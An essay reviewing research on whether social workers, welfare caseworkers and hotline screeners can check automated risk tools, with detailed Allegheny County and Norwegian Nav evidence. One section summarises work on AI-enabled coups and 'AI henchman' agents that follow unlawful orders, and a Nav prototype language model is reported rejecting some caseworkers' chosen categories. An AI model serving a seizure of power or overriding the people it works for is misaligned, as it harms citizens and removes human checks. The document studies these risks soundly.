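# Professional discretion as a safeguard against automated systems: can professionals check the organisations they work for?

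## What professional discretion is and how automated tools enter it

Professional discretion is a trained worker's freedom to judge what to do in an individual case, within the limits set by rules and resources. Social workers use it when they decide whether a family needs a visit, nurses when they decide how closely to watch a patient, and welfare officers when they decide what help a jobseeker should get. Many of their employers now also use software that recommends what to do in the same cases and, in some places, makes the decision.

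A teacher calls a child-protection hotline to report that a seven-year-old keeps coming to school hungry. The worker who takes the call must either screen the report in, which means the agency investigates, or screen it out, which means the agency takes no further action. She has the teacher's account, the agency's records on the family, a written rule about neglect and a queue of other calls. Her computer also shows a risk score, which ranks the child by the predicted chance of a future event, such as removal from home. The software that produces the score is a decision-support tool, because a person still formally decides. Screening out a report with a high score, or screening in one with a low score, is an override.

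Many employees have some discretion in their work, but a professional also has specialised training, a code of ethics, duties to the client that do not come from the employer, and often a licence that a regulator can take away. The hotline worker has a duty to the child even when her manager would like the case closed. People dispute whether that makes her a safeguard against her own agency, and her discretion also gives her power over the family. The boundaries of the category are unclear. Many job-centre counsellors hold no licence, and a nurse who reviews claims for a private insurer is a professional but not a public servant.

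Researchers distinguish discretionary space, which is the set of decisions a worker may make, from discretionary reasoning, which is how she reaches and justifies them (Petersen, Christensen and Hildebrandt, *The Role of Discretion in the Age of Automation*, 2020). An employer can reduce a worker's discretionary space with little effect on her reasoning. Petersen and colleagues review a Swedish study in which caseworkers handling debt had lost much of their freedom to plan their own work as standards multiplied, but still chose which facts mattered and how to argue from them. In their own fieldwork in Danish child protection, Petersen and colleagues found that social workers reached their judgements by consulting one another, which is evidence against seeing discretion as one person's whim.

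### Why rules leave gaps, and what workload does to them

The standard account of this kind of work comes from the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. In *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969), he used the term street-level bureaucrat for a public employee who constantly deals with citizens, works with considerable independence and can greatly affect citizens' lives. He wrote mainly about police officers, teachers and lower-court judges. His later book, *Street Level Bureaucracy*, also covered welfare departments and legal services offices.

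Such workers have room for judgment partly because legislators write rules in advance and for everybody. A statute that requires the hotline worker to investigate neglect cannot settle whether a particular hungry child is neglected. Public expectations also conflict. Lipsky observed that people want officials to treat everyone alike and also to judge each case on its merits, while some residents press for harsher treatment of groups they dislike. The worker handling the case usually has to resolve the conflict.

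How workers use their discretion depends a great deal on how much time they have. Lipsky argued that because they are short of staff and information, they rely on simplifications (rough mental categories for sorting people) and routines (habitual ways of working). A police officer who breaks up a bar fight may have no time to find out who started it, and so arrests both people. City judges with tens of thousands of cases a year set bail without knowing the defendant's background. These shortcuts save time and spare workers some anxiety, but they also allow workers' attitudes to affect their decisions. The policing studies that Lipsky drew on found that officers were lenient with offenders who seemed penitent and harsh with those who showed disrespect. Clients had little influence over how workers did the job, because the expectations that shaped it came mostly from other people.

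Lipsky combined other researchers' studies of three occupations in American cities, and he did not measure how often the shortcuts did harm. But the mechanism he described is directly relevant to automated tools, because agencies that buy a risk score hope to correct hurried, inconsistent judgement, and a hurried worker has good reason to treat the score as one more shortcut.

### From the street to the screen to the system

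In 2002 the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued that computers were changing who exercises discretion. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official meets the person and judges the case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, staff still handle individual cases, but they follow a computer's prompts and fill in fixed fields and templates. In a system-level bureaucracy, the system decides and no official looks at ordinary cases. An example would be a speeding fine triggered by a roadside camera and sent to the driver without any official reviewing it.

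On this account, discretion remains at the last stage but passes to the people who develop the technology, who become the system-level bureaucrats, as Petersen and colleagues summarise the argument. Somebody still has to decide how many months out of work should count as a weak link to the labour market. If a designer draws that line badly, the mistake harms everyone the system covers, not just one caseworker's clients. Some welfare services have already reached this stage. According to Andresen and Nygaard (2026), in *Menneske og maskin* ("Human and machine"), the initial assessment of jobseekers' needs in Australia runs automatically on administrative data and standard questionnaires, with no caseworker directly involved.

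The shift is neither automatic nor complete. Laws that call for human judgement are hard to turn into code, so Denmark's government reached an agreement in 2018 to simplify new legislation, replacing "subjective" criteria with "objective" ones wherever it could. Software also does not always give managers the control they expect. Petersen and colleagues cite a 2010 case study by Tony Evans, who found that management's systems for directing practice had very limited effect. They also cite Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein on how automation may lose a worker's ability to revise her criteria while she is still thinking through an unfamiliar case. An algorithm's criteria change only after the decision, if at all.

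### Four ways a tool can enter a decision

Classifying an agency as screen-level or system-level does not determine what a particular worker can do about a particular result. The hotline could use software in the decision about the hungry child in any of four ways.

The tool may only advise the worker. Its score appears beside the teacher's report, and she screens the case in or out without having to explain her decision. She can give the score any weight, including none, but she usually cannot change it or correct a wrong entry in the records it is based on.

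The system may set a default, marking every case above a certain score for investigation unless the worker argues against it in writing or to a supervisor. She formally has as much authority as before, but agreeing takes a click, while disagreeing takes perhaps ten minutes and leaves her name on the file if the child later comes to harm. In an office as short of time as the ones Lipsky described, that difference could lead workers to accept the default in many cases.

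The classification may also be binding, meaning that the worker has no authority to change it. She can still influence it through how she answers the tool's questions, and she can act afterwards by helping the family to appeal or by telling management that the tool is wrong. If she learns which answers lead to which result, she may start to slant her answers towards the result she wants, which is also a form of discretion, but one that neither her manager nor the family can see.

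Finally, software may draft the record she bases her decision on, for instance by condensing a family's file into a page or turning the call into notes. She still makes the whole decision and can edit the text, but she can correct only the errors she notices. She may notice a false sentence, but the text doesn't show what was left out, so her control depends on whether she can get the original material and has time to read it.

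One product can do several of these things, and its official description is not enough to establish which of them staff face. An advisory score works much like a default once managers begin asking staff why they departed from it. This is a problem for any law that requires a human in the decision.

### What workers do with a score

Even when a tool only advises, people can rely on it too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which includes following bad advice and failing to act because no warning appeared. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard a machine's output even when it would help. Experiments have found that people give up on an algorithm sooner than on a human judge who made the same mistake.

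Thea Snow's *From satisficing to artificing* (2021) was an early attempt to find out which of these categories social workers fall into. She interviewed 13 children's services practitioners at four sites about three tools, one American and two British. One tool applied fixed rules, and the other two had learned patterns from data. Each interview lasted about an hour and included three invented cases for the practitioner to talk through.

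Nine of the 13 people combined the tool with their own judgement, which Snow calls "artificing". Five ignored it, and one deferred to it. (Two people showed more than one pattern, so the figures add up to 15.) Many of the nine treated the score as a reason to look at a case again. One said that a score of 20 on a report already set aside would make them review the case, though it might not change their mind. The person who deferred had said earlier that flags would not guide her decision. But when Snow asked her about a child with five flags whom she had no worries about from her own contact, she said she would investigate at once. Snow suspected that this came more from caution than from faith in the tool. Snow found nobody who let a low score overrule their own worry.

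The workers who combined the two had five things in common. They understood roughly what data the tool used and how it worked, admitted that human judgement has limits, thought the tool useful, had some opportunity to modify it or comment on it, and found that its results tended to fit their experience. Snow found broadly the reverse among those who ignored the tool. Some dismissed the software because they believed it could not use qualitative information, although both learning tools drew on case notes. Training did not explain the difference, since people with the same training understood the same tool very differently. The clearest example of the opportunity to comment comes from two users of the rule-based tool, who both knew that its data were out of date. One had complained repeatedly without result and ignored the tool. The other had joined a pilot to make the data more current, and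 she used the tool despite the flaw.

The fifth condition is awkward because a worker who relies on a tool when it agrees with her gets little correction from it. Snow treats this as confirmation bias, and she found signs of bias in seven of the nine who combined tool and judgement. Several said they would be warier of a boy with a low risk rating because an almost identical case had gone wrong the week before. Her categories also describe what people did with a tool, not whether the tool was right, so "ignoring" would include a worker who had good reason to disregard a bad score.

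This evidence is early and comes from a small group. Practitioners at two of the four sites were not yet using their tool in everyday work and answered hypothetically. The tools' designers arranged the interviews, and Snow had only practitioners' own descriptions of their behaviour. Some practitioners feared that deference would grow once the tools became routine.

### The judgements that come before the decision

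Snow's categories assume that the worker has a view, the software has produced a result, and she then weighs one against the other. Fieldwork in Norway suggests that much of the judging happens before this comparison. Volckmar-Eeg and Andresen (2025), in *Detective Work and Invisible Assessments*, studied caseworkers at Nav, the country's labour and welfare administration, as they worked out what help people needed. They found that caseworkers searched many sources for clues and built each assessment from many small judgements about what a piece of information meant.

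An earlier paper from the same fieldwork, *Navs profileringsverktøy og Nav-veiledernes behovsvurderinger* (Andresen and Volckmar-Eeg, 2023), describes in detail how caseworkers assess jobseekers' needs. The researchers conducted 55 interviews and sat beside 26 of the interviewees while they went through cases. In a short formal decision, the caseworker places a jobseeker in one of a few categories of need, which affects the schemes and benefits open to that person. Before that, she checks at least four computer systems, by one caseworker's count, and chooses how far back to read. She looks for "red flags", such as a string of brief jobs or sick notes with several different diagnoses. One caseworker described reading every doctor's letter in light of the client's education and work history. Offices could interpret even a plain fact like weak Norwegian differently. One tended to treat it as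 grounds for intensive help, while another might note that the person had just held a job without the language.

Caseworkers wrote little of this reasoning down. A manager said they saved it on the hard disk "up here" and pointed to the head. Some worried that clients, who can read their files, would find the assessments hurtful. The rules also kept information about municipal services, such as social assistance, out of the state's systems, and some caseworkers thought their judgement counted only if a doctor or course provider had written it down. The next caseworker therefore often had to start again, and clients had trouble challenging reasons that only a caseworker remembered.

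Nav has had an advisory tool in this process since 2018. It applies fixed rules to employment records and a few answers that people give when they register, then suggests a category. The answers could be misleading. One caseworker called people who had reported a health problem and learned that they had only had a cold. One client had ticked "other problems" because he was training to be a professional boxer and had no time for a job. Some caseworkers did not know the tool existed, but offices used its suggestions to distribute cases, and people it classed as able to manage alone could go to a national digital unit instead of a local office. The tool could therefore affect how a case was handled before the caseworker with the authority to disagree had opened it.

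Andresen and Nygaard later tested a more ambitious tool with 16 Nav staff, a research prototype that Nav has not put into use. The prototype shows a summary of the client with red flags and missing information. The caseworker selects the facts she considers relevant, and a language model proposes a category and drafts the reasons. She can choose a different category, and the model then normally writes reasons for that one, but in a few trials it rejected her choice. For one invented client, a mother with sole care of two children, staff asked for a category nine times. The model proposed the middle level of help eight times and the lowest level once, because the staff at that computer had not selected her work history, her past courses or her messages to Nav.

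## The argument that professionals can check an organisation, and the objections

The argument for treating professionals as a safeguard has five premises:

1. An organisation's aims, such as saving money, working fast and meeting targets, can conflict with its clients' rights.
2. The organisation builds those aims into the tools it chooses.
3. A professional owes the client duties that do not come from her employer.
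4. She knows things about the case that the tool does not take into account.
5. She has the authority to act on what she knows.

If all five premises hold, she can stop some of the wrongs that the organisation or its tool would otherwise do. At the child-protection hotline, she could have the hungry child's case investigated despite a low score, or leave a family alone despite a high one. But a workplace can easily satisfy only four of the five.

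### Whether the employer's aims conflict with the client's

English social services had conflicting aims in the 1990s. Under the "community care" reforms, many social workers became care managers, who assessed people's needs and arranged services for them. *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Social Work and the (Exaggerated) Death of Discretion* (Evans and Harris, 2004) reviews research by Lewis and Glennerster, who concluded that the government mainly wanted to stop the growth of social security spending. Most frontline staff, however, had welcomed the reforms because they thought the aim was to put users first. The chief inspector of social services advised practitioners to assess need rigorously but to take care, when recording needs that would go unmet, not to raise unrealistic expectations. Clients could read their files, so a full record would have shown them which of their needs were not being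 met.

When cost conflicts with a client's interests, the organisation is not always wrong. The political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who spent eight months as a receptionist at an American antipoverty agency, argues in *When the State Meets the Street* (2017) that public servants have to be efficient, fair, responsive to individual needs and respectful, and that these demands often conflict. Efficiency matters because public money is limited and citizens expect it to go as far as possible. A worker who resists a budget to help one family may leave less help for another family she does not see.

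The second premise also holds for some tools but not others. Carey and Singh (2026), in *The problem of AI use in social work with children and families*, cite an interview study which found that English councils adopting transcription software cared more about efficiency gains than about the effect on clients. But an agency may buy a risk score because its staff treat similar families differently, and that reason serves clients. Finding out which aim a tool serves usually takes some research. If managers set the score that triggers an investigation according to how many investigators they can afford, the budget helps determine which families are investigated, even though the screen shows only a number.

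### Duties from outside the employer

The American sociologist Eliot Freidson gave the best-known account of why a professional might answer to someone other than her manager. *Professionalism, the Third Logic* (Freidson, 2001) compares professionalism with two other ways of organising work. Under consumerism the market decides what workers do, and under bureaucracy managers decide. Under professionalism, people with specialised knowledge control their own work. They train and certify their own members, have an exclusive right to do certain tasks, and are supposed to put the quality and usefulness of their work above profit.

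Licensing and widely recognised qualifications could help a nurse refuse when her hospital wants her to follow a bad recommendation. She could lose her licence for unsafe care, so she has more to fear than her manager's displeasure, and other hospitals recognise her qualification if she has to leave. A job-centre counsellor without a licence doesn't face that risk and has no such qualification to help them find work elsewhere.

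Freidson was describing an ideal type, a deliberately pure model for comparison with real occupations, and salaried social workers differ greatly from it. Carey and Singh also report limited evidence that social workers use their ethics codes consciously or consistently. They think this is partly because workers are short of time and partly because it is hard to turn an abstract principle into a decision about a particular child. So the third premise is mostly true on paper, but the existence of a duty is poor evidence that a worker will act on it.

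### What the worker knows, and what the job does to her

Zacka gives a more careful version of the claim that the worker has knowledge that the tool lacks. Some questions, such as what respect requires or when fairness should give way to need, have no good general answer, so the state leaves much of the weighing to the people closest to the case. Zacka thinks this makes them full moral agents, even when they are among the agency's lowest-paid staff.

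The same work also wears that capacity down. On Zacka's first morning, the agency had stopped seeing people without appointments, just as poor families were starting to apply for help with heating. He had to turn them away, and a man with two screaming children swore at him. Barely three hours into the work, Zacka heard himself reply that he was just doing his job. He took comfort in thinking he could have done nothing else. That afternoon, a case manager mentioned that she had a free slot and told him to send her anyone he thought needed to be seen.

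Zacka argues that workers under this kind of pressure drift towards one of three narrow outlooks. Some become indifferent and just process cases, some become enforcers who look for cheating, and others become caregivers who devote themselves to certain clients at the expense of the rest. Each outlook brings relief because the worker can focus on one concern instead of balancing four. Dedicated and skilled people can slip into any of them without breaking a rule.

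This is a more serious problem for the safeguard argument than ordinary incompetence. A worker has to notice that something is wrong before she can override a result, and Zacka argues that ethical questions "do not come with a label". An indifferent worker may have all the authority she needs but see no reason to use it. Part of Zacka's remedy is for agencies to keep some variety among their staff, because colleagues with different outlooks keep one another alert. A tool that replaces conversations between colleagues with a score could weaken this protection even if everyone kept their formal powers, although Zacka did not study such a tool. He also left for-profit agencies out of his book, because their managers have to serve shareholders as well as clients.

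### How much authority survives the rules

Evans and Harris wrote about whether social workers still had much authority. Some scholars argued that managers had taken control through budgets, procedures and computers. David Howe, whom Evans and Harris treat as the clearest representative of this group, argued in 1991 that other people determined everything in social work except matters of style. A second group, following Lipsky, found that frontline workers still had considerable discretion.

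Evans and Harris think that both groups went wrong by treating discretion as something a worker either has or lacks. They draw on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut because it exists only as the space inside a ring of restrictions. Dworkin distinguished three senses of the word. A worker may need judgement to apply a standard, have the final say within the rules, or set the criteria herself. Howe's side looked for the third kind, did not find it, and concluded that discretion had died out. The weaker kinds may even have grown, because workers have to judge whether each new rule applies. If a person with a mental illness refuses to go into hospital, the social worker can treat this as a refusal of necessary treatment and turn to mental health law, or treat it as a complaint about the hospital and consider services at home.

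Workers also stretch rules on purpose. Where eligibility criteria were tight, care managers had an incentive to classify clients as highly dependent, and Lewis and Glennerster found one council with a surprisingly large number of "high need" elderly people. Another council scored risks and needs on a standard matrix and worried that staff would manipulate it. An audit of 307 cases found the scoring highly consistent. Evans and Harris ask whether staff were consistently following the policy or bending it, and say the anecdotes they had heard pointed to bending.

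The claim that more rules can create more discretion is well supported for a manual of guidance but much more doubtful for software that produces a binding classification. Evans and Harris were writing about criteria in ordinary language, such as "danger to life, limb, physical or emotional health", which somebody has to interpret each time. Once a designer has turned the phrase into a formula, much of that interpretation is done before the case arrives. Workers keep some influence over what they enter, but they may not know how the formula uses it.

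Professionals who keep their discretion may also use it in ways that help the organisation. Evans's later paper, *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Management and the Corrupted World of Service*, suggests that frontline staff may use their discretion to bridge gaps between policy and practice that senior managers have created. A worker who quietly fixes a bad system's problems case by case helps her own clients, but she also makes the system look better than it is. To check the organisation as well as individual decisions, somebody has to collect these fixes and show them to a person who can change the system.

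### Power over clients, and who authorised it

A parent is unlikely to see professional discretion as a protection when a social worker has just removed their child. Zacka concedes that frontline discretion risks arbitrary treatment, domination, bias and corruption. English research gives some support to these concerns. One study of three social work teams in a single council found no common approach to deciding who could have an assessment, and in some teams informal judgements reinforced the pressure to ration. Another found that care managers often failed to involve service users in their own assessments.

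Defenders of discretion can cite Bovens and Zouridis's argument that automation only moves this power to the software's designers. They can add that a client can at least argue with a caseworker. This is a fair reply to the claim that software abolishes arbitrariness, but it does not show that the caseworker's power is benign. Evans and Harris conclude more modestly that discretion is neither good nor bad in itself and that each use should be judged in context.

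An agency could try to keep the protection and limit the power by letting workers override freely in the client's favour but requiring a second opinion before they override against the client. This might work for a benefit claim. It fails at the hotline because the child and the parents may both be clients, and what protects one may harm the other.

There is also a democratic objection, since voters can remove the legislators who wrote the neglect statute but not the worker who decides what counts as neglect. Molander, Grimen and Eriksen (2012), in *Professional Discretion and Accountability in the Welfare State*, accept that extensive discretion threatens both the rule of law and democratic control over how officials carry out policy. They hold that two kinds of measure can ease these tensions, though nobody can remove them entirely. Structural measures narrow a worker's discretion or constrain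 how she uses it, while epistemic measures try to improve her reasoning. They concentrate on epistemic measures because they understand accountability as the justified use of power, and a worker justifies a decision by giving good reasons for it.

*Measures of accountability and delegated discretion in activation work* (2019) considers accountability measures in Norway's labour and welfare service, where frontline staff motivate, compel and help people to move into work. The article concludes that these tasks call for professional discretion more than administrative discretion. If that is right, limiting what staff may decide is unlikely to be enough, because much will still depend on how well they reason.

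Accountability through reasons, though, requires that somebody can inspect the reasons. The Nav caseworkers whom Andresen and Volckmar-Eeg interviewed kept much of their reasoning in their heads. The prototype that Andresen and Nygaard tested, by contrast, would normally write reasons for whichever category the caseworker picked, so a well-written justification is weak evidence that anybody reasoned about the choice. The reply by Molander and colleagues works best where workers record their own reasons before they see a draft.

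### Codes that serve the profession or the employer

Carey and Singh doubt that ethics codes are as independent of the employer as the third premise requires. A government that wants to cut services can redefine a protective principle such as autonomy as rational choice, and tell people to arrange their own help. Codes can also strengthen professionals and managers against the parents and young people who have no choice about dealing with social services, because a profession that describes itself as the client's guardian has a good argument for more powers.

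Freidson knew this criticism well but still defended professional monopolies and credentials as socially valuable. He argued in part that the institutions supporting professionalism are too useful to capital and the state for either to dismiss. This may explain why professions survive, but it is not entirely reassuring to clients, because an institution that is useful to the state may be slow to confront it.

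A code can still help a worker who has already decided to object. "My professional rules forbid this" is harder for a manager to dismiss than "I don't like it", particularly if a regulator outside the organisation enforces the rules. But the protection then comes from the regulator and from the worker's willingness to speak. The code gives her little protection if the regulator takes no interest in software, or if it can discipline individual nurses but has no power over the hospital that bought the tool.

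### Blame without control

The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term moral crumple zone for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, the person protects the technology and the organisation behind it by taking the blame. A hotline worker with a queue of calls, ten seconds to look at a score and her name on the decision would fit the description. The policy scholar Ben Green has made a related criticism of laws that require human oversight.

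Social work had a similar problem long before risk scores. Evans and Harris describe how vague policy can suit politicians and senior managers. It gives staff the flexibility to make an unworkable system work, and it lets their superiors blame them for departing from procedure when a case goes badly wrong. In mental health policy, for example, the government told services to concentrate on people with "severe and enduring" illness but left the definition to local managers, who in turn left professionals to choose between patients.

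Workers protect themselves when they expect blame. Some deny having any discretion, as Zacka did at his reception desk. Others follow procedure strictly even where it harms the client, or write the file with a future inquiry in mind. Agreeing with a risk score in the file is an easy form of protection, since few inquiries criticise a worker for investigating a family that the software had marked as dangerous.

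The usual reply is that organisations should hold a worker responsible for a decision only if she had the time, information and authority to make it differently, and should record in the file what the tool advised and who set it up. This is right, but it leaves a difficulty for the safeguard argument, because the people who would have to grant the time and authority often benefit from the present arrangement.

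### Refusal, and work that no longer needs consent

A government or company that wants to do something wrong on a large scale has usually needed many people to go along with it. If a president wants the tax office to audit political opponents, staff have to choose the names, open the files and send the letters, and any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. If software does all three jobs, the president no longer needs their cooperation.

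Several recent works on AI and state power rely on this reasoning. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group that could replace soldiers and officials with obedient AI systems would no longer need those people's cooperation to seize a country. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, apply the reasoning to everyday government work. They argue that AI agents able to do computer-based work as competently as human experts may follow unlawful orders much more readily than human employees would, unless developers design the agents to refuse. They use the term "AI henchman" for an agent whose loyalty to its superior has no legal limit.

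The tax example comes from a shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025). The article points out that soldiers and officials have a duty to refuse illegal orders and good reason to fear punishment, whereas nobody can meaningfully punish an AI agent. Citizens also can't count on suing afterwards, because American law gives the government and its officials wide immunity. It proposes that Congress fund government AI agents only if they follow the law. Before using an agent, an agency would have to show by a specified test that the agent refuses to break core laws, including constitutional and criminal law.

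O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan make their firm demand only for the government's most coercive domestic powers, and they name surveillance, investigations, prosecutions, law enforcement and incarceration. Benefit fraud investigations would arguably qualify, and taking a child from home is coercive by any normal standard, but most welfare decisions are less coercive. The typical wrong in welfare work begins with a threshold, a target or a reading of the rules that is lawful, or that no court has yet examined, rather than with an order that a decent official would recognise as a crime. The harm is spread across thousands of small decisions, and no single caseworker is asked to do anything dramatic enough to refuse. An AI agent that obeyed constitutional and criminal law might apply the same threshold without objection.

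The point about numbers does apply, even in an agency without AI agents. A binding classification or an automatic letter already reduces how many employees can see what is happening and slow it down. If 400 caseworkers think a rule is unfair, they can make it difficult to apply by asking for guidance, helping with appeals or working to rule. Evans and Harris call working to rule one of the most powerful tools in conflicts between workers and managers. Staff can also use the same tactics against a good policy. One study that Evans and Harris review found that inconsistent use of priority systems was undermining an effort to direct help to the people who needed it most.

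### When overrides reduce errors

Even a conscientious worker with real authority will sometimes override a tool that was right. Whether overrides help on balance depends on three quantities. Suppose the tool errs in a share *e* of cases, workers catch a share *c* of its errors, and they wrongly override a share *f* of its correct results. The final error rate is then

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

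The errors that remain after workers review a tool's results are the ones they miss plus the ones they add. If a tool is wrong about 100 of 1,000 reports and workers catch half of those errors, 50 remain. If they also overturn 5% of the 900 correct results, they add 45 errors, for a total of 95, and the error rate falls only from 10% to 9.5%. If they overturn 6% of the correct results, they add 54 errors and the rate rises to 10.4%, which is worse than using the tool alone.

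Overrides reduce the error rate only when *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, which means that more than half of all overrides have to be right. In this example, the break-even value of *f* is about 5.6%. The worker has to be more accurate than the tool only in the cases where she overrides it. This gets harder as tools improve. If a tool errs in 2% of cases and workers still catch half of the errors, the break-even value of *f* falls to about 1%.

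The formula assumes that each case has two possible outcomes, so changing a wrong answer always gives the right one. With three or four categories, as at Nav, a worker can correctly reject the tool's answer and still choose a wrong one. The shares also depend on working conditions. If managers require a written explanation for every override, *f* will probably fall, but *c* may fall too, because a busy worker will let some real errors pass. Controlled studies have tried to measure these effects.

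Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad, which hardly anyone believes. Suppose missing a child in danger is ten times as bad as investigating a family needlessly, and the tool's 100 errors are 20 missed children and 80 needless investigations. Workers catch 15 of the missed children and 35 of the needless investigations, but wrongly override 54 correct results. Whether their overrides do more good than harm then depends on how many of those 54 mistakes are missed children rather than needless investigations.

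| | Children missed | Needless investigations | Total errors | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 20 | 80 | 100 | 280 |
| Workers' 54 mistakes all add investigations | 5 | 99 | 104 | 149 |
| 20 of the 54 mistakes screen out a child in danger | 25 | 79 | 104 | 329 |

Both groups of workers have the same *c*, *f* and error rate (10.4%), but one group nearly halves the harm while the other increases it. An evaluation that reports only the overall error rate would not show this difference.

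The weight of ten is invented, and data cannot determine the right one. A family that has been through a needless investigation might choose a much lower weight than a child-protection manager would. None of the practitioners in Snow's interviews set aside their own worry because of a low score. If hotline workers generally behave like that, they will tend to find more children in danger when they override the score, but also to investigate more families who have done nothing wrong.

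## Allegheny County: child protection workers who override a risk score

Researchers need real cases in which they know a tool was wrong to measure how often workers catch its errors, and they rarely have them. A software fault at the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, produced thousands of such cases. The hotline has used a risk score since August 2016, and for roughly the first year and a half the fault often caused workers to see the wrong score.

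### How the tool works

A team of academics led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology built the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for the county. They developed the first version from nearly 77,000 reports of suspected abuse or neglect made between 2010 and 2014, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The tool uses county records of past contact with child welfare, the criminal and juvenile courts and behavioural health care for everyone named in a report. The first version also used public benefits records.

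For each child, that version predicted the chance of a new report within two years if the agency screened the current report out, and the chance of entering foster care within two years if the agency screened it in. The software converted each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and showed workers only the highest score among the children on the report. In an example from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), an older child scores 12 for placement and 15 for a new report, a younger one scores 7 and 11, and the worker sees 15. The second version, introduced in November 2018, dropped the prediction of new reports because a family can be reported repeatedly without any serious abuse or neglect.

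State law requires the county to investigate reports of physical or sexual abuse, so the score matters only for the rest, such as neglect, truancy and drug use by parents. These made up 82% of reports after the county introduced the tool, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024). A call screener takes the call, looks up the family's records, runs the tool and recommends what to do. A supervisor sees the recommendation and the score and makes the final decision. The investigator who later visits the family does not see the score.

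For most reports, the score was only advisory. A placement score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory screen-in", but a supervisor could still screen the report out if they documented the reasons.

### What workers did with wrong scores

The fault occurred when the software looked up a family's history and wrongly got back zeros. The tool could therefore score a parent with a long record as if they had none, although workers could still find the correct records themselves. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the scores workers saw and the decisions they made. Nobody could ethically have set this up as an experiment, since it would have meant giving staff false information about real children. The comparison directly tests whether workers know something the tool has missed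 and have the authority to act on it.

The study covered 11,802 reports from August 2016 to December 2017 on which workers could choose whether to screen in. Workers were using the tool. They screened in about 45% of cases both before and after it was introduced, but the rate rose from 58% to 71% among cases whose recalculated score called for a mandatory screen-in.

But workers also used their own judgment. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and only about 30% of the others. The investigations suggest they were right, because the agency went on to offer services in more than half of the underscored cases they had screened in, compared with 15% of the others. Workers screened in cases that should have had a mandatory flag at about the same rate however low the displayed score was, even when it was more than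 12 points too low.

Workers also resisted some scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of all cases that displayed a mandatory flag, but only 57% of those where the flag was a mistake.

This is some of the best evidence that professional discretion can work as a safeguard, but a "wrong" score here means one that the software miscalculated. A correctly calculated score can still be a poor guide to the danger a child is in, and the study doesn't show how often workers notice when this happens.

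In 2022 Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova re-analysed the data in a second paper, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They found that the errors were not random, because the features of a case partly predicted the size of its error. Since the fault tended to leave out families' history, many of the families who were scored too low probably had files that would have worried anyone who read them.

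The errors also mostly understated risk. Of the 10,946 reports in the second paper, 53% had a score that was too low and 24% had one that was too high, often by only a point or two. Almost 2,000 reports lacked a mandatory flag they should have had, but only 41 had one by mistake. Workers screened in those 41 more often than unflagged reports, and there were hints that the investigations found less, which would fit automation bias, but there were too few cases for the researchers to be sure. So there is good evidence that workers protect children whose risk the tool underrates, but very little on whether they protect families it wrongly flags.

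De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that two working conditions helped. Workers had the original call and the full records as well as the score, and they had learned to screen reports before the tool existed. The second condition will not last. Of the nine county call screeners other researchers interviewed in 2021, four had never done the job without the tool.

### The racial gap with and without the workers

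Black children in Allegheny County are more likely than white children to have a report screened in. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues examined how large this gap would have been if the tool had made the decisions alone. They applied a hypothetical policy of screening in every child with a score of 15 or more to reports from 2016 to 2018, and compared the results with the workers' actual decisions. They initially reported a gap of 20 percentage points under the tool alone and 9 under the workers.

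The county then told the researchers that it used different data and different rules for excluding cases, and sent them a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the whole analysis with it in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. Fogliato and colleagues used their own data to make a similar comparison between reports that involved at least one Black child and all other reports.

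| | Black children screened in | Comparison group screened in | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stapleton and colleagues** | | | |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| **Fogliato and colleagues** | | | |
| Workers before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 |
| Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 |
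| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 66% | 51% | 15 |

Both analyses found a much larger gap under the tool alone. The gap in the workers' own decisions hardly changed after the county introduced the tool, so they seem to have kept the tool from widening the gap rather than narrowed it.

The 17.9-point figure probably overstates what the workers prevented. In the corrected data, the invented policy would have screened in about 59% of Black and white children, while workers screened in about 47%. Some of the difference may come from the choice of 15 as the cut-off, which in the original analysis gave almost the largest gap of any cut-off from 10 to 20. Fogliato and colleagues avoided this problem by having the hypothetical tool screen in the same share of reports as the workers did. They found a smaller gap under the tool alone, 15 points, but it was still well above the workers' 9.

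Fogliato and colleagues attribute the narrower gap to information that workers considered besides the score. They found that workers responded to scores in much the same way whether or not a child was Black. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes one worker who thought that a prison term from ten years ago had no bearing on a family's situation today. If such records are more common in Black families' files, discounting them would narrow the gap even if no worker intended it.

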